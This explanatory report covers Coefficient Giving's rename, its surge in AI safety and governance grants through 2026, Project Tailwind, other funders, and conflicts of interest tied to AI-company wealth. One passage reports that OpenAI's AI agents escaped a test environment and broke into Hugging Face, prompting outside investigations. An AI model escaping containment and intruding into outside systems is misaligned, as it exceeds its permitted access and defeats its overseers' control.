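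Berger also defended the movement's less popular causes. Smith asked whether it bothered him that many traditional philanthropists find work such as shrimp welfare weird. Berger accepted that "being weird is a cost", but he thought philanthropy was the right source of money for causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack majority support. Smith also asked why Coefficient did not do more to protect American democracy. Berger said it did spend money on helping the United States flourish, but that other problems were more neglected.

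There is even less evidence that Coefficient changed its name to escape political attacks on AI safety funders. It could have had that motive, since an organised lobby against AI safety regulation had appeared by 2024. Smith reported that Coefficient's connection with effective altruism had helped make it a target for people in the industry who think safety fears are overstated. But he was describing the situation in September 2026, well after the change, so the new name had evidently not stopped the hostility.

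By October 2026, parts of the federal government had also become hostile to effective altruism. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) responded to a post by the US Department of War that promised "Americanism, not effective altruism", and quoted an internal White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families". Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped found the movement, was defending it, and cited The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with its principles support them. His examples are poor evidence of why Coefficient changed its name, because the leadership team was already considering a new one in February 2025.

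Criticism from outside the government continued through the end of 2026. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026), an economist trained in international development, told effective altruists that they had not invented cost-effective philanthropy. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. The second complaint is harder for Coefficient to avoid under any name, since Berger himself has remarked on how much of the movement's infrastructure it funds.

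## AI safety and governance grants from the announcement to December 2026

AI safety grants were already growing fast when Open Philanthropy changed its name. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving reported that its grants for technical AI safety had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It made more than 200 of these grants in 2025, averaging under $800,000 each.

Much of the increase came through a request for proposals (RFP), an open call for applications that the technical team published in early 2025. After slow spending in 2024, the team had concluded that money and skilled people were now scarcer than good research ideas. It changed its approval process for this RFP to make decisions faster, and other teams considered similar changes. The RFP was open by March 2025, eight months before the announcement, so neither the new name nor the funds can explain this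 growth.

### A cautious forecast that proved wrong

Berger wrote in the March letter that Coefficient had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was funding a range of work that seemed useful in many possible futures. He had once doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed, but he admitted that people who expected very rapid progress had predicted recent years better than he had. Claire Zabel was building a team to work out what Coefficient should do if transformative AI arrived within a few years.

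Three of the longest-serving staff who worked on big-picture AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left during 2025. Coefficient lost their experience when it was about to make much larger grants. Berger was glad that other organisations could now support such work, but he saw a growing need for researchers who could turn it into plans for grants. He called rebuilding an AI research team a "potential priority" for 2026.

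Berger also warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers were short of time and helping to create a new organisation takes far more work per dollar than renewing a grant. He was willing to accept slower growth that year because he thought new organisations could bring greater benefits in later years.

By September 2026, Coefficient no longer expected slow growth. That month, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on track for 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals are higher than those in the March letter because they include security and training people for the field as well as technical research. They also count money when Coefficient promises it, and grantees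 will spend some of it over two or three years.

Coefficient said the work was urgent mainly because it thought transformative AI might arrive sooner than it had expected, and because it was preparing for a possible wave of new donors. It reasoned that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

It had also made approval easier. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient first spoke with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, the founder of an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved an initial $10 million for the institute 12 days later. That is impressively fast, but fewer people now have the chance to catch a mistake.

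### Larger grants and new organisations

The biggest early grant went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab that Coefficient had helped to start. Redwood received it in November 2025, the month of the announcement, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts the amount at $36,566,000. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over a further two years. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, more than double what it had received in the previous four years.

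Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is its largest ever for AI safety. It is bigger than Coefficient's 2025 total for technical AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Both conditions concern Resolution's growth, which is easier to check than whether its research succeeds.

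Coefficient confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after a first conversation. A small part of the grant is for Resolution to pass on to researchers elsewhere. Coefficient will be Resolution's only funder at first, although Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources later. Coefficient has therefore created a large organisation that, for now, depends on one funder, which Berger called a structural risk in 2024.

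In September 2026 Coefficient opened a public call for people to start more such organisations. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. Coefficient is looking for founders of similar institutions in AI by using talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. It thinks many suitable people work at the leading AI companies.

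Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding for Project Tailwind:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and build a team over 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Back an exceptional founding team or expand a proven organisation |

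Successful teams can ask for more money before their first grant runs out. Coefficient will consider public-benefit corporations, a type of company with a stated social purpose, but it prefers nonprofits. It doesn't promise to answer every application.

The AI governance team was making a similar change. It had hoped to keep its own RFP open indefinitely but closed it on 25 January 2026 so that staff could look for gaps in the field and fill them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* had discouraged applicants from proposing new organisations with broad aims, and usually offered first-time grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year. This contrasts sharply with Resolution, although the RFP covered a different field. Coefficient still expected its governance grants to grow, and hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

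*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 EA Forum post by a member of Coefficient's AI staff, explains why the team couldn't both judge incoming proposals and find founders for new projects. Staff wanted dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors, but had not received good applications for many of them. Finding founders takes far more time than judging proposals. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that there were perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world.

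One commenter, who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the shortage could be holding back so much money. Evaluators at that fund, a smaller AI safety funder, move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. The commenter named five established groups that could each use another $10 million and asked why not just give it to them.

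A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some groups were deliberately looking for other funders, some could use more money only for work below Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting for staff to review them. The first two reasons are good, but the third tends to support the commenter, because a promising group waiting for a review might be better off with a quick, imperfect decision. Coefficient's later changes to its approval process suggest it partly agreed.

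Another commenter thought the 2017 grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wanted Coefficient to examine publicly what went wrong. The case is a useful warning for anyone creating large organisations quickly, because a funder can help a new institution grow without keeping any control over what it becomes.

### How Coefficient compares with other funders

Coefficient remains by far the largest funder of AI safety, but others are growing faster. The estimates below date from August 2026 and rely mostly on what the funders have published.

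| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI | $0 | $250m |

On these figures, Coefficient's share of the five funders' giving would fall from about 76% to 58%, although its own giving would more than double. The numbers are rough, since the forecast for Longview doubles its total for the first half of the year and some money may appear twice when one funder gives through another. The $400 million for Coefficient is higher than its own figure of $351 million, probably because it includes all the public grants from two funds, one of which also supports effective altruism community work.

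The $1 billion forecast seems at first to conflict with Coefficient's total budget. Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in 2026 across all causes. In July, Coefficient had raised its 2026 allocation for the charities GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. If AI received the other $1 billion, nothing would be left for farm animals, scientific research or biosecurity, but biosecurity alone had already received more than $150 million.

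The $2 billion figure is probably too low. Berger told Smith in late August that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as in 2025, when it gave over $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) also describes rapid growth well beyond the GiveWell allocation. This evidence makes the forecast for AI credible.

AI grants have not crowded out global health funding so far. The new GiveWell allocation is nearly double what Coefficient had directed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. Coefficient's largest grant of any kind is for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient says it is paying $212 million of the $276 million total and GiveWell the rest. It calls the larger GiveWell allocation a "one-off surge" and attributes it mainly to the money it expects from Good Ventures and other funders.

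Good Ventures is also paying for most of the growth in AI grants. The May forum post projected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone in 2026, plus more from "dozens" of other AI safety funders whom Coefficient advises, some of whom could give billions. The governance RFP mentioned more than 20 philanthropists who wanted to hear about grants that Coefficient recommends. Taking or wanting advice doesn't necessarily mean paying into the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, and neither document gives a figure for these donors' contributions.

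Project Tailwind's grants start at $200,000, and the governance team preferred to leave grants below $200,000 a year to other funders. One of those funders, the Long-Term Future Fund, closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017. EA Funds, which ran it, replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund started with only about $1 million, is open to donors of all sizes, and usually makes grants below $150,000.

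EA Funds also made a good case against relying too heavily on Coefficient's new approach. A funder that decides what should exist and then looks for a founder will miss projects it never thought to ask for but could have found through open applications.

### The fortunes expected from AI companies

Coefficient's plans depend partly on donations that have barely begun. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees would together have about $370 billion to give. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion, which Berger rounded up to roughly $40 billion. He compared this amount to four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth of all American giving.

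Much of this money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not to AI companies' staff. Ransohoff valued the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for everyone at Anthropic, or $15 billion a year at the same rate. Five months later, Olson (2026) valued the OpenAI stake at about $130 billion in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. The two estimates may use valuations from different dates, but the $90 billion gap shows how uncertain the total is.

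Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, also questioned the rate of giving. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion with Berger, he said that even wealthy people tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, $370 billion would produce about $5.5 billion annually. Reich was especially worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax benefit but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger was less concerned because he believed these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that the average could include accounts that pay out nothing for decades. He also thought the $5.5 billion estimate could prove far too low, since people who expect AI to transform the world soon have a strong reason to give quickly.

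Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that valuation, the company's pledge is worth $75 billion. But the company's pledged shares will go to a fund that Anthropic owns, not to Coefficient. Olson also reported that much of Anthropic's safety research would stay inside the company.

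Coefficient could still receive a lot of money from the founders and employees. Smith described it as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger told the Asterisk audience that he expected new donors to defer to organisations like his for "well under 50 percent" of the money. He told Smith that nobody really knew how much Coefficient would handle.

### Can AI companies' fortunes pay for independent scrutiny?

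In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood, whose chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Berger told Smith that such expertise would not exist without philanthropy, because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves".

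TNW objected that money from AI shares would make scrutiny of AI companies depend on those companies' valuations. If the shares fell sharply, budgets for outside investigators could shrink just when the companies were under pressure to cut corners. This is a sound argument about the future, but it doesn't fit Coefficient well today, because most of its money comes from Good Ventures, and most of that fortune came from Facebook. Coefficient could also protect grantees from a crash by paying for several years in advance, as it has begun to do with Redwood and Epoch.

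Anthropic's shareholders pose a harder problem. If the company's founders and staff become major donors, Coefficient will be choosing who examines both Anthropic, the source of those donors' wealth, and its main rival, OpenAI. Even a fair investigation of OpenAI could look suspect if Anthropic shareholders had paid for it.

Coefficient already has a close personal link to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the seven co-founders who made the 80% pledge. He joined Anthropic in early 2025. He no longer manages Coefficient's grants, but a June 2026 copy of the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving* still lists him on its board, alongside Moskovitz, Tuna, Berger and Makan.

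Smith put the suspicion to Berger, mentioning the hostility between the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied. He said Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes in the dispute as others. He also said it shares notes and many interests with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on using AI against disease.

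Berger's reply fairly describes where Coefficient's money comes from and whom it works with, but it does much less to answer the worry about independence. Good relations with OpenAI's foundation don't make Coefficient independent of AI companies, and Karnofsky's position plainly creates a personal stake on the board, if not among the grantmakers. A convincing answer would include rules on when board members must step aside and on whether shareholders in an AI company can pay for investigations of that company or its rivals. Berger offered no such rules in the published interview. None of this shows that Anthropic has influenced any grant.

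Reich's broader objection would apply even to donors without such conflicts. He sees large-scale philanthropy as a form of power that deserves scrutiny because it uses private wealth to influence public life. He thinks philanthropists should pay for experiments and then ask voters or legislatures to adopt the ones that work. In his view, the danger grows when donors try to change public policy directly, so the objection is more relevant to Coefficient's governance grants and its new policy work in Washington than to laboratory research.

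Berger replied that Reich demanded too much public justification from people using their own money to pursue their idea of a better world. He also repeated his argument that philanthropy can help people whom governments overlook, such as the poor in other countries. This defence works well for global health but is weaker for American AI policy, where voters have a direct interest and can make their own demands. However, AI will also affect people in other countries who have no vote.

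Reich still recommended Coefficient to newly rich people who want to give effectively and quickly without hiring a large staff. His support carries some weight because he is a long-standing critic of large-scale philanthropy, though he once sat on GiveWell's board and Asterisk discloses that it receives money from Coefficient.
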